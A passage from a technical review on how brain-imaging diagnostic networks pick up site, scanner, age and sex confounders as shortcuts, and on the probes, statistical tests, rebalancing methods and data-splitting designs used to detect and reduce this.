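| Controls misclassified, confounder not assigned | 16.4% | 7.8% | 8.6% |

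Accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 points, but the effect on individual groups was much larger. When the confounder was near the disease, the network missed 26.5% of the patients without the confounder but 6.1% of those with it.

Theory predicts a small gain. If the network's evidence of disease followed a bell curve and gave 84.8% accuracy alone, combining it optimally with the confounder would raise accuracy to about 86.7%. The network would then detect 92.5% of the patients with the confounder and 73.1% of those without it. Its actual results were close to this, so it seems to have weighted the planted confounder about as heavily as the 70/30 split justified.

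The 84.8% is a measured reference, not a true ceiling, because a better network might exceed it without any confounder. The comparison is still convincing because the simulated people, the starting weights and the training-test split were the same each time.

Knowing the ground truth also makes it easier to judge a correction. When Stanley and colleagues gave more weight in training to the rarer combinations of disease and confounder, accuracy returned to 84.3% and 84.9% in the two confounded versions, and the confounder's effect on detection and false alarms almost disappeared. Another method, unlearning, trained the network until a classifier could no longer predict the confounder from its features. But when the confounder was near the disease, the gap in detection attributable to it was still 12.2 points. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3% in the version without a confounder.

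A third method trained separate networks for people with and without the confounder. It left a gap of about 23 points even in the version without the planted change, because the training sets had different proportions of patients. In real data, researchers could easily have blamed the gap on some unrecorded difference between the groups.

Researchers can also vary the strength of a planted effect. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) used SimBA to make two sets of 312 brains, with an average local change twice as large in one as in the other. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, instead varied how closely the planted effect was associated with the label. They added a small square to real chest X-rays used to train a network to detect a collapsed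 lung, and tested the network on X-rays where the square was equally common in both classes. They compared detection rates between patients whose X-rays fitted the training pattern and those whose X-rays did not. The gap was 0.02 with no square in the training images, 0.39 when the association in training was 75%, 0.74 at 85% and 0.91 at 95%. At 100% it was 1.00, meaning the network detected every patient who fitted the pattern and none of the others.

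Planted effects are simpler than the confounders in pooled scans. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA is limited to local changes in shape and simulated brightness artefacts, while real images contain many interacting confounders. Stanley and colleagues planted only changes in shape, and they caution that their results may not apply directly to real data. Changing the scanner usually alters contrast, noise and sharpness across the whole image, so a correction that works for a small change in the shape of the putamen might not work for scanner differences.

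## Testing whether a trained model uses a shortcut

Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach for a real disease without using confounders, so researchers need other ways to find out whether a network trained on real scans uses a shortcut. The simplest tests show only that the network's features contain information about site, age or sex. More demanding tests alter the image or the features and measure how the diagnosis changes. Several statistics relate the network's features or predictions to the metadata.

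### Probes

Researchers probe a network by freezing its weights and training a small classifier on its internal features to predict something other than the diagnosis. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues trained a Parkinson's classifier on about 80% of the 1,880 scans described earlier, which came from 41 sites and 19 scanner models. To probe it, they replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict site, scanner model or sex. The table shows the accuracy on the other 402 scans.

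| Prediction | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 2 | 74% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Site | 41 | 71% |

The disease network did not receive these three facts during training, yet its features contained information about all of them. The percentages are not directly comparable. Men made up 65% of the test set, so a probe that always predicted "man" would have scored 65%. The sex probe was correct for 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. The site probe did far better than chance but could identify only about 20 of the 41 sites.

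A successful probe for site does not prove that the network uses site information, or even that its features contain a trace of the scanner. Features that reflect only the disease can reveal the site when the two are associated. In the two-hospital example, a perfect disease detector would flag 900 of the 1,000 people at hospital A and 100 of the 1,000 at hospital B. A probe that predicted "hospital A" for everyone flagged and "hospital B" for everyone else would be 90% accurate. The Parkinson's pool could produce a milder version of this effect because one contributor, the OASIS study, supplied only healthy people. Probing only healthy people would avoid it.

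### Untrained networks as a control

A network may also carry site information that it did not learn. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* tested this by probing three copies of the same network. One had trained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank and another on computed tomography (CT) scans, both without diagnostic labels. The third still had random weights. The study scored each probe with

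$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{bAcc} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right)$$

where bAcc is balanced accuracy and $K$ is the number of possible answers, so guessing scores 0 whatever the number of sites. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. These are the site scores for features from the deepest layer, averaged over repeated splits of the data:

| Network | Six ABIDE-I sites | Six ABIDE-II sites |
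|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Trained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Trained on CT | 0.926 | 0.79 |

Site probes on untrained networks of two other designs averaged 0.92 and 0.99 on ABIDE-I. Random filters still pass on differences in contrast, sharpness and head position, which a simple classifier can learn to use. A high probe score therefore cannot show that training taught a network to recognise the site. Souza and colleagues did not probe an untrained copy of their Parkinson's network, so some or all of the 71% may not depend on training.

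Neither pretrained network was reliably better than the untrained one at predicting age, sex or autism, so the study could not show that comparing them would detect a real effect of training. Its results do show that a single split of the data can easily mislead. On one split, a probe for autism scored 0.241 with the brain-trained network and 0.084 with the untrained one, a difference of 0.157. Over 50 splits, the average difference was only 0.023.

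A disease classifier trained on confounded data would be expected to encode the confounder more strongly than these general-purpose networks did. Yet Achara and colleagues found that probes for sex barely distinguished networks trained on deliberately sex-skewed data from those trained on balanced data. In ADNI, the probe's AUC was 0.793 for the skewed network and 0.756 for the balanced one. For one type of network trained on chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.924 and 0.909, although worst-group accuracy was much lower for the skewed network.

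The team also removed the sex-predicting direction from the skewed networks' features, and classification performance did not change. The features may have encoded information about sex in other directions, so the unchanged performance is weak evidence that the networks ignored sex.

### Masking part of the image

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses a shortcut by removing part of the image. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, 2026) did this with 7,216 two-dimensional MRI images, each showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. Diagnosis and source were closely linked, since 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images came from a single collection and most of the tumour images came from elsewhere.

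Asare made one version of each image with the background blacked out and another with the brain blacked out. Asare trained separate simple classifiers on each version to predict the diagnosis from the features of three frozen, general-purpose networks. Asare also fine-tuned all the weights of networks on whole images to predict the diagnosis, then tested them on the masked versions. Guessing the diagnosis at random would give 25% accuracy.

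| | Whole image | Brain only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on frozen features | 91.5–93.8% | 90.8–94.4% | 84.1–88.5% |
| Fine-tuned networks | 94.2–95.9% | 93.2–94.6% | 25.8–40.3% |

The background alone was enough to predict the diagnosis for most images. Some of the predictive information may have come from the outline of the blacked-out area, which can show whether the slice runs across the head or from front to back. But the fine-tuned networks relied little on the background, since removing it lowered their performance by at most 1.3 percentage points.

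Their fall to near chance without the brain does not show that they made no use of the background. The fine-tuned networks had not been trained on images with the middle blacked out, and might have failed on them even if they normally used the background. The small drop in performance without the background is better evidence that they relied little on it, because most of each image still resembled the training images.

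Neither result rules out a shortcut that uses the brain region of the image, where the scanner also affects contrast and noise. Asare could still predict which of two collections a tumour image came from using the fine-tuned networks' features, with 82.3% to 86.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the larger collection. Many T1-weighted studies remove everything outside the brain before training, so masking the background cannot test for the scanner cues that remain in their images.

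### Changing only the site

A more general test changes only the suspected cue in a scan. The altered image is called a counterfactual because it shows what the scan would have looked like if, for example, it had come from another scanner. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image-generating network to add or remove a shortcut and measures how much the classifier's predictions change. Comparing accuracy between people with and without the cue is less conclusive, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

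Counterfactual images are particularly useful when every available test set has the same bias as the training data, according to *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). The method assumes that no unrecorded variable influences both the cue and the rest of the image, though the paper notes that real data probably violate this assumption. For example, if one hospital's patients have more advanced disease, a generator that learns the hospital's "look" may also learn to shrink the brain.

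Scans of the same person on several machines, like those Warrington and colleagues collected, show how real images change with the scanner. A network that gave the same volunteer different diagnoses on different scanners would clearly be sensitive to the machine. These datasets are small and consist mostly of healthy people, so they can reveal false positives but not missed disease.

Vigneshwaran and colleagues changed a network's features instead of its images. In their Parkinson's study, removing site information from the penultimate layer lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so site accounted for more than a third of the network's performance above chance.

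This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe provides, but the 0.09 could overstate the model's reliance on site. When site and disease are associated, a model that removes site may also remove some of the disease signal. Calculating the AUC within each site would help to distinguish this loss from the loss of the shortcut. A site shortcut cannot raise the AUC within a single site, so a fall there would mean that the method had damaged the disease signal.

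Souza and colleagues used mediation analysis to reach a similar conclusion about their own Parkinson's network. The analysis splits the association between true and predicted diagnosis into an indirect part, which passes through the site the probe assigned to each person, and a direct part. For site, the indirect part was 1.50 and the direct part was 1.49. For scanner model, they were 0.73 and 2.00. Sex was not associated with the diagnosis in their data, so they did not analyse it further.

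The mediation result is less convincing than the counterfactual one. The probe guessed site from the same features the model used for diagnosis, and some sites had many more patients than others. Even if those features reflected only the disease, the probe would assign people who looked ill to the sites with more patients, and site would appear to mediate the diagnosis. The two studies also share several researchers and may share data, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

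### Comparing heat maps

An attribution map, or heat map, estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. Checking whether the bright areas fall on the disease in a few maps can be misleading. In Asare's tumour images, the brightest point fell inside the tumour at most 25.5% of the time, although the networks were about 95% accurate on the full test set. For three of the networks, the maps placed 33% to 42% of their weight in the outer tenth of the image, yet blacking out the background lowered those networks' accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

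Achara and colleagues turned the comparison of region rankings described earlier into a method called OSCAR. For brain scans, it ranks 95 anatomical regions by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across the test set. It then calculates the partial correlation between the tested network's ranking and that of a network that predicts sex, adjusting for the ranking of a diagnostic network trained on data balanced by sex. A high value suggests that the tested network relies more than the balanced one on regions useful for predicting sex.

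For the ADNI network trained on heavily skewed data, the partial correlation was 0.89. Zero is not quite the right comparison, because all three networks may favour the same regions for reasons unrelated to bias. If every pair of rankings had a correlation of 0.7, for instance, the partial correlation would be

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.7^2}{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.41$$

The 0.89 is well above this. In the chest X-ray experiments, the partial correlation moved towards zero as the training data became more balanced, which is what a useful measure of bias should do.

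OSCAR may be less suitable for detecting a scanner shortcut. A change in contrast or noise affects the whole brain, so a network that relied on it might not favour particular regions. The method also needs a comparison network trained on balanced data, which is impossible if each site contributed only patients or only controls. Even when it works, OSCAR shows that two networks rely on similar regions, which is weaker evidence than a change in the network's diagnosis after an intervention.

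### The Confounding Index

The Confounding Index measures how easily a variable could mislead a given training method. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) calculates it by training the same kind of classifier repeatedly on increasingly biased data. The bias $b$ runs from 0, where patients and controls are each split equally between two sites, to 1, where all the patients come from one site and all the controls from the other. The two-hospital example has a bias of 0.8.

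They test each classifier on two sets of people. In one, the link between site and diagnosis runs in the same direction as in training, and in the other it is reversed. The difference in AUC, accumulated over all levels of bias, is

$$\Phi = \int_0^1 \left[\text{AUC}_{\text{same}}(b) - \text{AUC}_{\text{reversed}}(b)\right] db$$

They repeat the process with the sites swapped in training, and the index is the larger of the two results. A value of 0 means the variable has no effect, and 1 is the maximum. For example, if both AUCs started at 0.70 and changed steadily to 0.95 and 0.35 as the bias grew, the index would be 0.30.

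The calculation assumes that the first AUC rises with bias and the second falls. It also requires researchers to match the groups on every other potential confounder, which can exclude most of the data. Ferrari and colleagues started with 2,226 people from the two ABIDE releases but had about 150 left when they tested sex as a confounder, partly because the releases included only 142 autistic women and girls.

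The classifier was a logistic regression that predicted autism from 296 FreeSurfer measurements. Site had a higher confounding index than sex, and was about as confounding as an age gap of 11 years, for which the index exceeded 0.6. Handedness had no confounding effect, so studies that admit only right-handed people may be excluding participants unnecessarily.

The index does not depend on how biased a particular dataset is, so it can help researchers decide which variables to match before a study begins. For the same reason, it cannot show whether an existing network uses a shortcut. A high index for site suggests that the method would learn to use site if trained on biased data, but a network trained on balanced data could still be sound. Calculating the index for a deep network would also require training the network dozens of times.

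Ferrari and colleagues argue that an earlier method overestimates confounding. The method shuffles the diagnoses within each site, retrains the classifier, and attributes any remaining accuracy to site. In the two-hospital example, however, shuffling does not break the link between the image and the disease. After shuffling, 90% of the people at hospital A still have the label "patient", and 90% of them really are patients. Across both hospitals, the shuffled label matches the true one for 82% of people (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A classifier with no access to the hospital could therefore still learn the disease from the shuffled labels, and the method would wrongly attribute its accuracy to the hospital.

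### The Con-score

The Con-score applies to a single trained network. Rane and colleagues designed it as part of DeepRepViz, a tool for inspecting a network's final features. For a variable $c$, such as age or sex, the score is

$$\text{Con-score}(c) = R^2_c \times \lvert \cos\theta \rvert$$

The first term measures how well a linear model can predict the variable from the network's final features. In the second term, $\theta$ is the angle between that model's weights and those of the network's last layer. The cosine is near 1 when features that indicate the variable also drive the prediction, and 0 when the two sets of weights are orthogonal. The score therefore checks whether the features encode the variable, as an ordinary probe does, and also whether the last layer uses the same direction.

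Rane and colleagues trained three networks on T1-weighted scans of 12,000 UK Biobank participants. For the network that predicted heavy drinking, sex had the highest Con-score of the eight variables tested, at 0.35, and most of the people it classified as heavy drinkers were men. For the network that predicted speed on a test of joining dots in order, age scored 0.3. Both networks predicted poorly, explaining 2.6% and 6.6% of the variation in their targets, so a modest contribution from sex or age could account for much of what they had learned.

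The measure assumes that linear models fit both relationships well. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a true signal associated with the same variable. In the two-hospital example, a perfect disease detector with a single final feature would have a Con-score of about 0.6 for hospital, even though it used no information about the scanner. This is because its one feature predicts the hospital fairly well, and the cosine is always 1 when there is only one feature. Rane and colleagues reasonably describe the score as a measure of confounder risk, and a high value is a reason to investigate further.

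### The partial confounder test

The disease detector passes a test that compares only people with the same diagnosis. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, introduced the partial confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the model is unconfounded. If $y$ is the true diagnosis, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $c$ the confounder, this means

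$$\hat{y} \perp c \mid y$$

or that the prediction is independent of the confounder among people with the same diagnosis. The test shuffles the confounder between people in a way that preserves its association with the diagnosis. With two diagnoses, this amounts to shuffling the sites among the patients and, separately, among the controls. If the real predictions are more closely related to site than almost all the shuffled versions are, the test rejects the null hypothesis. It needs no retraining and no access to the network's features.

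A companion, the full confounder test, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the confounder accounts for the model's predictions entirely. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests on predictions from UK Biobank data, with 1,000 permutations. A low p-value is bad news in the partial test, where it indicates confounding, but good news in the full test, where it indicates that the confounder is not the whole explanation. The two-hospital example gives a different pattern for each kind of network:

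| What the network uses | Partial test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Disease only | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Hospital only | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Both | Rejected | Rejected |

Spisak reports that the partial test keeps false alarms at the intended rate and has high power, even when the relationships are not linear or normally distributed. Applied to models trained on functional MRI from 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounders and showed that leading correction methods sometimes failed to prevent confounding.

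Rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove that a model uses scanner effects. Souza and colleagues note that one of their pooled studies mainly recruited people newly diagnosed with Parkinson's, while another covered a wider range of the disease. A model that detected only disease would give patients in the second study higher scores on average, so its predictions would vary with site among patients. Differences between sites are harder to explain this way among healthy people, so researchers should analyze patients and healthy people separately. Failing to reject the null hypothesis in a small sample is weak evidence that a model does not use a shortcut.

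### Which results support which conclusion

These tests have different blind spots, so two of them together can support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

| Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A probe can identify the site, and does equally well on an untrained copy of the network | The scans contain site information, but the network may not use it |
| Predictions vary with site among people with the same diagnosis | The network uses a shortcut, or the people differ between sites, for example in disease stage |
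| Predictions also change when only the scanner's mark changes | The network is sensitive to the scanner |
| Removing site from the features lowers the AUC in the whole pool but not within single sites | The network gained accuracy from a site shortcut |
| In a large sample, predictions vary with diagnosis within each site, but not with site within each diagnosis | The network detects the disease, with no sign of a shortcut through site |

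A network that is sensitive to the scanner may be using the scanner's mark only to correct measured volumes, which is not a shortcut. The direction in which its predictions change helps to distinguish the two. In the two-hospital example, where disease was more common at hospital A, a network that used the shortcut would predict a higher probability of disease whenever a scan was made to look like one from hospital A, whoever the person was. A network that only corrected volumes would not be expected to shift towards disease in general.

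Most of these comparisons become impossible when site fully determines the diagnosis. If every patient comes from hospital A, shuffling the sites among the patients changes nothing, and no single site has both patients and controls. Researchers can still alter the images or scan the same people on both machines. Otherwise they need new data in which site no longer determines the diagnosis, such as scans of healthy people from hospital A.

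## Selecting, balancing and splitting the scans

Researchers can deal with some confounding before they train a network, by choosing which scans to pool, how much weight to give each one and which to keep for testing. How much this can help depends on which combinations of site and diagnosis the pool contains.

### The overlap condition

Suppose hospital A scanned only patients and hospital B scanned only controls.

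| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 1,000 |

The hippocampus measures 3.0 ml on average in the patients and 3.3 ml in the controls. If $d$ is the effect of the disease and $s$ is the effect of using hospital A's scanner instead of hospital B's, then

$$d + s = -0.3$$

One equation cannot determine both the disease effect and the scanner effect. Either could account for the whole difference, or the disease could shrink the hippocampus by 0.6 ml while hospital A's scanner adds 0.3 ml to the measurement. More scans from the same two groups would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect. Subtracting each hospital's average from its own scans would remove the whole difference, including any part due to disease.

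Suppose hospital A also scanned 100 controls, whose average is 3.2 ml. If the controls at the two hospitals are alike, comparing them gives $s = -0.1$. Comparing patients with controls at hospital A gives $d = -0.2$. Adding a few people to an empty cell of the table can therefore help separate $s$ from $d$ more than adding thousands to the full cells.

Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, treat a site difference as a causal effect, meaning the change in a person's measurements if a different site had scanned them. Estimating it from ordinary pooled data requires overlap, also known as positivity. For every site $s$ and every combination of characteristics $x$ in the pool,

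$$P(\text{site} = s \mid x) > 0$$

For a diagnostic classifier, $x$ has to include the diagnosis, and the condition then fails twice in the table above. Overlap is not enough, because an unrecorded variable could still affect both where people went for their scan and what their brains look like. Scanning the same people at every site avoids most of these problems.

Datasets often overlap poorly even when diagnosis is ignored. Bridgeford and colleagues compared 27 functional MRI datasets with more than 1,700 people, matching scans only on age, sex and continent. In 242 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets, fewer than 30 scans remained after matching, so their method produced no result. In one pair, one dataset contained only women and the other only men, with no overlap in age. The method found a significant difference in about two thirds of the remaining 109 pairs. A conventional test that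 adjusted for the same three variables found differences in 26.9% of its comparisons, and almost none where overlap was low. A researcher could easily mistake the lack of detected differences in those low-overlap comparisons for evidence that the datasets were comparable.

### Matching, subsampling and weighting

If every combination is present but some are rare, researchers can rebalance the pool. They can match each patient with a similar control, such as one of the same sex and about the same age from the same site, and discard anyone left unmatched. They can also subsample, keeping an equal number of people from each group. In the original two-hospital example, the smallest groups have 100 people, so subsampling would keep 400 of the 2,000 scans.

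Inverse-probability weighting keeps all the scans but gives more weight to the rare combinations. To break the association between site and diagnosis $y$, each person gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid \text{site})}$$

Half the people in the pool are patients, so $P(y)$ is 0.5 for both diagnoses.

| | People | $P(y \mid \text{site})$ | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, hospital A | 900 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 500 |
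| Controls, hospital A | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 |
| Patients, hospital B | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 |
| Controls, hospital B | 900 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 500 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies each scan's loss by its weight. The hospital rule then has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, so the disease sign, at 0.70, becomes the better predictor. Weighting would not work if the pool had no controls from hospital A, because there would be no control scans from that hospital to weight.

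Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted scans that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{2000^2}{1800 \times 0.556^2 + 200 \times 5^2} \approx 720$$

That is better than the 400 left by subsampling, but the estimate now depends heavily on 200 people. Each of them counts as much as nine others, so a mistake in one of their diagnoses also has nine times the weight. Weighting can also have little effect in a deep network that memorises its training scans, since multiplying a loss by 5 changes little once the loss is close to zero. Weighting did work well on Stanley and colleagues' simulated brains. Some researchers combine rebalancing with training that separates disease from metadata inside the network.

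Suitable partners quickly run out when people are matched on several variables at once. In *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) instead used a propensity score, the probability that a person has autism given their age, sex and site. They estimated it by logistic regression, without any brain data, and paired autistic people with controls who had similar scores. If the score is correct, autistic people and controls with the same score have the same mix of ages, sexes and sites, although the two members of a pair may differ on these variables.

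Matching excludes more people when the groups differ more to begin with. Benkarim and colleagues kept 290 of 297 people from four ABIDE sites, but only 126 of 208 from the Healthy Brain Network (HBN), a study of young people with a range of psychiatric diagnoses. Going by the paper's counts, the best rule for predicting autism from site and sex alone would have a balanced accuracy of 56% in the ABIDE sample, so there was little to correct. In HBN it would reach 70%, partly because 79% of the autistic participants were male, compared with 49% of the controls.

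Age and sex are natural variables to match on, because they influence both the image and where a person is likely to be scanned. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, give the example of one site that recruits near a university and another that recruits from a retirement community, so that age affects who is scanned at each site. Matching on something the disease alters, such as memory scores or brain volume, would be a mistake, because it would discard the patients with the clearest disease.

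Matching also changes which people the results apply to. If patients are ten years older than controls on average, the matched sample will consist mostly of the younger patients and the older controls. A network that performs well on this sample may perform differently on typical patients.

Rebalancing only the training scans can make a better network look worse. On a random test set from the original two-hospital pool, a network that used only the disease sign would score 0.70, while one that used only the hospital would score 0.90. A researcher comparing those scores would choose the network that relied on the hospital shortcut, so the test scans need rebalancing too.

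### Ways of splitting the data

The choice of test scans determines which question an accuracy score answers.

| Design | Training scans | Test scans | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | All sites | Other people from the same sites | Accuracy on new people from the same mix of sites and diagnoses |
| Within-site | One site | Other people from that site | Accuracy when site cannot help |
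| Leave-site-out | All sites except one | The remaining site, repeated for each site | Accuracy at a new site similar to those in the pool |
| External cohort | One or more studies | A separate study | Accuracy in that study |

When the proportion of patients differs between sites, a random split lets a network score well by recognizing the site. Testing within one site prevents this, but that site may have too few people for a precise estimate, and the result does not show how well the network would work on scans from another scanner. The network can also still use age and sex to tell patients from controls if the two groups differ in them at that site.

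Leave-site-out testing has the same weakness when sites recruit in similar ways. Suppose that at every site the patients average 75 years old and the controls 65, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group. A network that estimated age perfectly and classified scans only by age would have a balanced accuracy of 84% at every held-out site, because the age gap there would be the same as at the training sites.

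AUC is undefined at a held-out site with only one diagnostic group. If that group is controls, accuracy measures only how often the network avoids false alarms, so a network that labeled every scan as a control would score 100%.

Researchers sometimes get around this by pooling the predictions from all the held-out sites to calculate a single AUC, but this can mislead when the proportion of patients varies between sites. Suppose two sites each scanned 100 people, with 60 patients at the first and 30 at the second. If a network gives everyone at the first site one score and everyone at the second a lower one, its pooled AUC will be 0.65 even though it detects no disease. If the second site gets the higher score, the pooled AUC is 0.35. The second case can easily arise in leave-site-out testing, because holding out a site with many patients leaves fewer in the training data, and a network trained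 on that data tends to give lower scores. Calculating the AUC within each site and then averaging avoids both errors.

A poor result at a held-out site can also be misleading. Soliman (2026), in *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated*, tried to predict from IQ how much 935 ABIDE participants had moved in the scanner. At all 19 sites, a model trained on the other 18 did worse than guessing the site's own average. But people moved more at some sites than at others, which would make the predictions less accurate even if IQ were related to movement in the same way everywhere. Similarly, a new scanner might raise a diagnostic network's score for every person by the same amount. The network would still rank patients above controls as well as before, but a fixed cutoff would classify too many people as patients. Reporting both the AUC and the balanced accuracy at each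 site helps reveal this.

An external cohort usually differs from the training data in more ways than a held-out site does, including admission criteria and disease stage. A single cohort can be unusually easy or hard. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* concludes that researchers need several external cohorts for a reliable result. It also finds that performance on new data improved when training scans came from a wider range of scanners and protocols.

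None of these designs works properly if information crosses the split, for example because researchers harmonised all the scans together before setting some aside.

### Differences that remain after matching

Matching removes the association between metadata and diagnosis, but participants in the training set can still differ from those in the test set. To measure the effect of these differences, Benkarim and colleagues sorted their matched pairs by propensity score and divided them into ten equal groups. They trained a logistic regression on five groups and tested it on each of the other five, using all 252 possible choices of training groups. For each test, they measured the distance between the propensity scores of the training and test participants. The table shows how this distance correlated with the AUC for predicting autism from functional MRI.

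| Correction applied to the brain data | ABIDE | HBN |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67 | +0.41 |
| Linear regression | −0.54 | +0.33 |
| ComBat, a harmonisation method, then regression | −0.60 | +0.39 |

In ABIDE, performance fell as the test participants became less like the training participants. The same happened with measurements of cortical thickness from T1-weighted scans. In HBN, performance rose instead. Sex probably explains much of this difference, since 36% of the matched HBN participants were female, compared with 2% in ABIDE. When male and female HBN participants were analysed separately, performance fell in both groups, as it had in ABIDE.

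The opposite signs mean that distance on the propensity scale is not a reliable guide to model performance, and that an average score can hide large differences between groups of people even when patients and controls are well matched. The small effect of the two corrections is weaker evidence. Matching had already balanced the variables they were meant to remove, so, as Benkarim and colleagues acknowledge, the corrections could not be expected to change much.

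### Routine hospital scans

Research studies choose their participants and control their protocols. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (Bottani et al., 2023) tested these approaches without chosen participants or controlled protocols, using scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area. It identified patients from the diagnostic codes in hospital records.

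The main confounders were contrast agent use and image quality. The contrast agent, gadolinium, is injected to brighten blood vessels and some lesions on a T1-weighted scan, and doctors request it only for some clinical questions. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* describes how these scans were rated for quality. Each image got a grade from 0 to 2 for contrast, for movement and for noise, and a grade of 2 on any of them marked it as low quality.

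Training sets that were unbalanced on these two variables inflated balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. Without the imbalance, performance was very poor. It was considerably lower than on ADNI in either case.

Leaving out one hospital at a time might not have exposed this. If doctors across the region use contrast agents for the same reasons, the association between contrast use and diagnosis will be similar at a held-out hospital. Matching only on site, age and sex would miss it too, so researchers using routine scans need to examine how and why each scan was made. The very poor performance after balancing may partly reflect errors in the diagnostic codes, which hospitals do not record for research.

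*Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI*, a British study, reports more encouraging results. Its model performed consistently across different scanners and protocols in the National Health Service, and was around 80% accurate on the 35% of scans on which it was most confident. The consistency is evidence that the model does not rely on differences between scanners, but it could still rely on a cue associated with later dementia at every hospital, such as the reason for the scan. The 80% figure is also not comparable with accuracy on all scans, because it covers only those on which the model was most confident.

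### Foundation models on unseen datasets

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of data, usually without diagnoses, so that other researchers can reuse their features. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested whether those features carry over to new brain datasets. They compared eight ways of turning a scan into features, including four foundation models, on 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen features from 16 datasets and tested them on the seventeenth.

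Few of the datasets had diagnoses in common, so the main label was the type of MRI scan: T1-weighted, T1-weighted with a contrast agent, T2-weighted or FLAIR. Identifying the scan type is much easier than diagnosis, which makes the results below more striking. All the figures are balanced accuracies, and the first two columns are averages over the ten datasets with more than one scan type.

| Source of the features | Scan type, same dataset | Scan type, unseen dataset | Identifying the dataset |
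|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| BrainIAC (trained on brain MRI) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| BrainFM (trained on brain MRI) | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| SAM-Med3D (trained on many organs) | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 3DINO (trained on many organs) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Always answering "T1-weighted" would have scored about 0.30 on the unseen datasets. All the classifiers did better, but even the best lost a quarter of its accuracy. The two models trained specifically on brain MRI did not do significantly better than an untrained network. When predicting sex on unseen datasets, the eight sets of features gave balanced accuracies from 0.51 to 0.69, where chance is 0.50.

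The other seven datasets each contained only one type of scan, and Luu and Tuchinov rightly scored them separately. Six of the seven had only T1-weighted scans, so a classifier that labelled every scan "T1-weighted" would have averaged 86% across all seven, more than the classifiers for seven of the eight feature sets.

3DINO's features revealed the dataset best and also transferred best, so revealing the dataset does not by itself explain the drop. Luu and Tuchinov instead attribute it to differences between datasets in the direction the features moved from one type of scan to another. They measured these directions in each dataset, and classifiers did better on unseen datasets whose directions agreed with those of the training data (a rank correlation of 0.60). Subtracting each dataset's average features did not help significantly, because that moves a whole dataset without changing its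 directions. They also tried four methods of removing or aligning dataset information, but none significantly improved the prediction of scan type for any of the eight sets of features.

Performance can therefore drop sharply on a new dataset even when a model doesn't use site as a shortcut, as Glocker and colleagues also found when they trained on one study and tested on the other. Luu and Tuchinov used only simple classifiers on frozen features, and a network trained further on brain scans might transfer better. Scan type also alters the whole image, while most diseases have subtler effects, so the results may not indicate how well a diagnosis would transfer.

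### Evidence of even performance across groups

In *Bias in Machine Learning Models Can Be Significantly Mitigated by Careful Training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2022) argue that well-trained models need not perform unevenly. They classified Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism from the volumes of 145 brain regions and, where available, a measure of white matter damage. They used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several kinds of classifier. They tuned the settings and preprocessing carefully but did not harmonise the data.

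The ensembles reached AUCs of 0.935 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.811 for schizophrenia and 0.631 for autism. For each disorder, the AUC did not differ significantly by sex, age group or study, or by race where the data allowed a comparison. A simple deep network without the careful preprocessing had similar average scores for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but its performance differed significantly between groups in most comparisons. Adding the preprocessing removed most of those differences.

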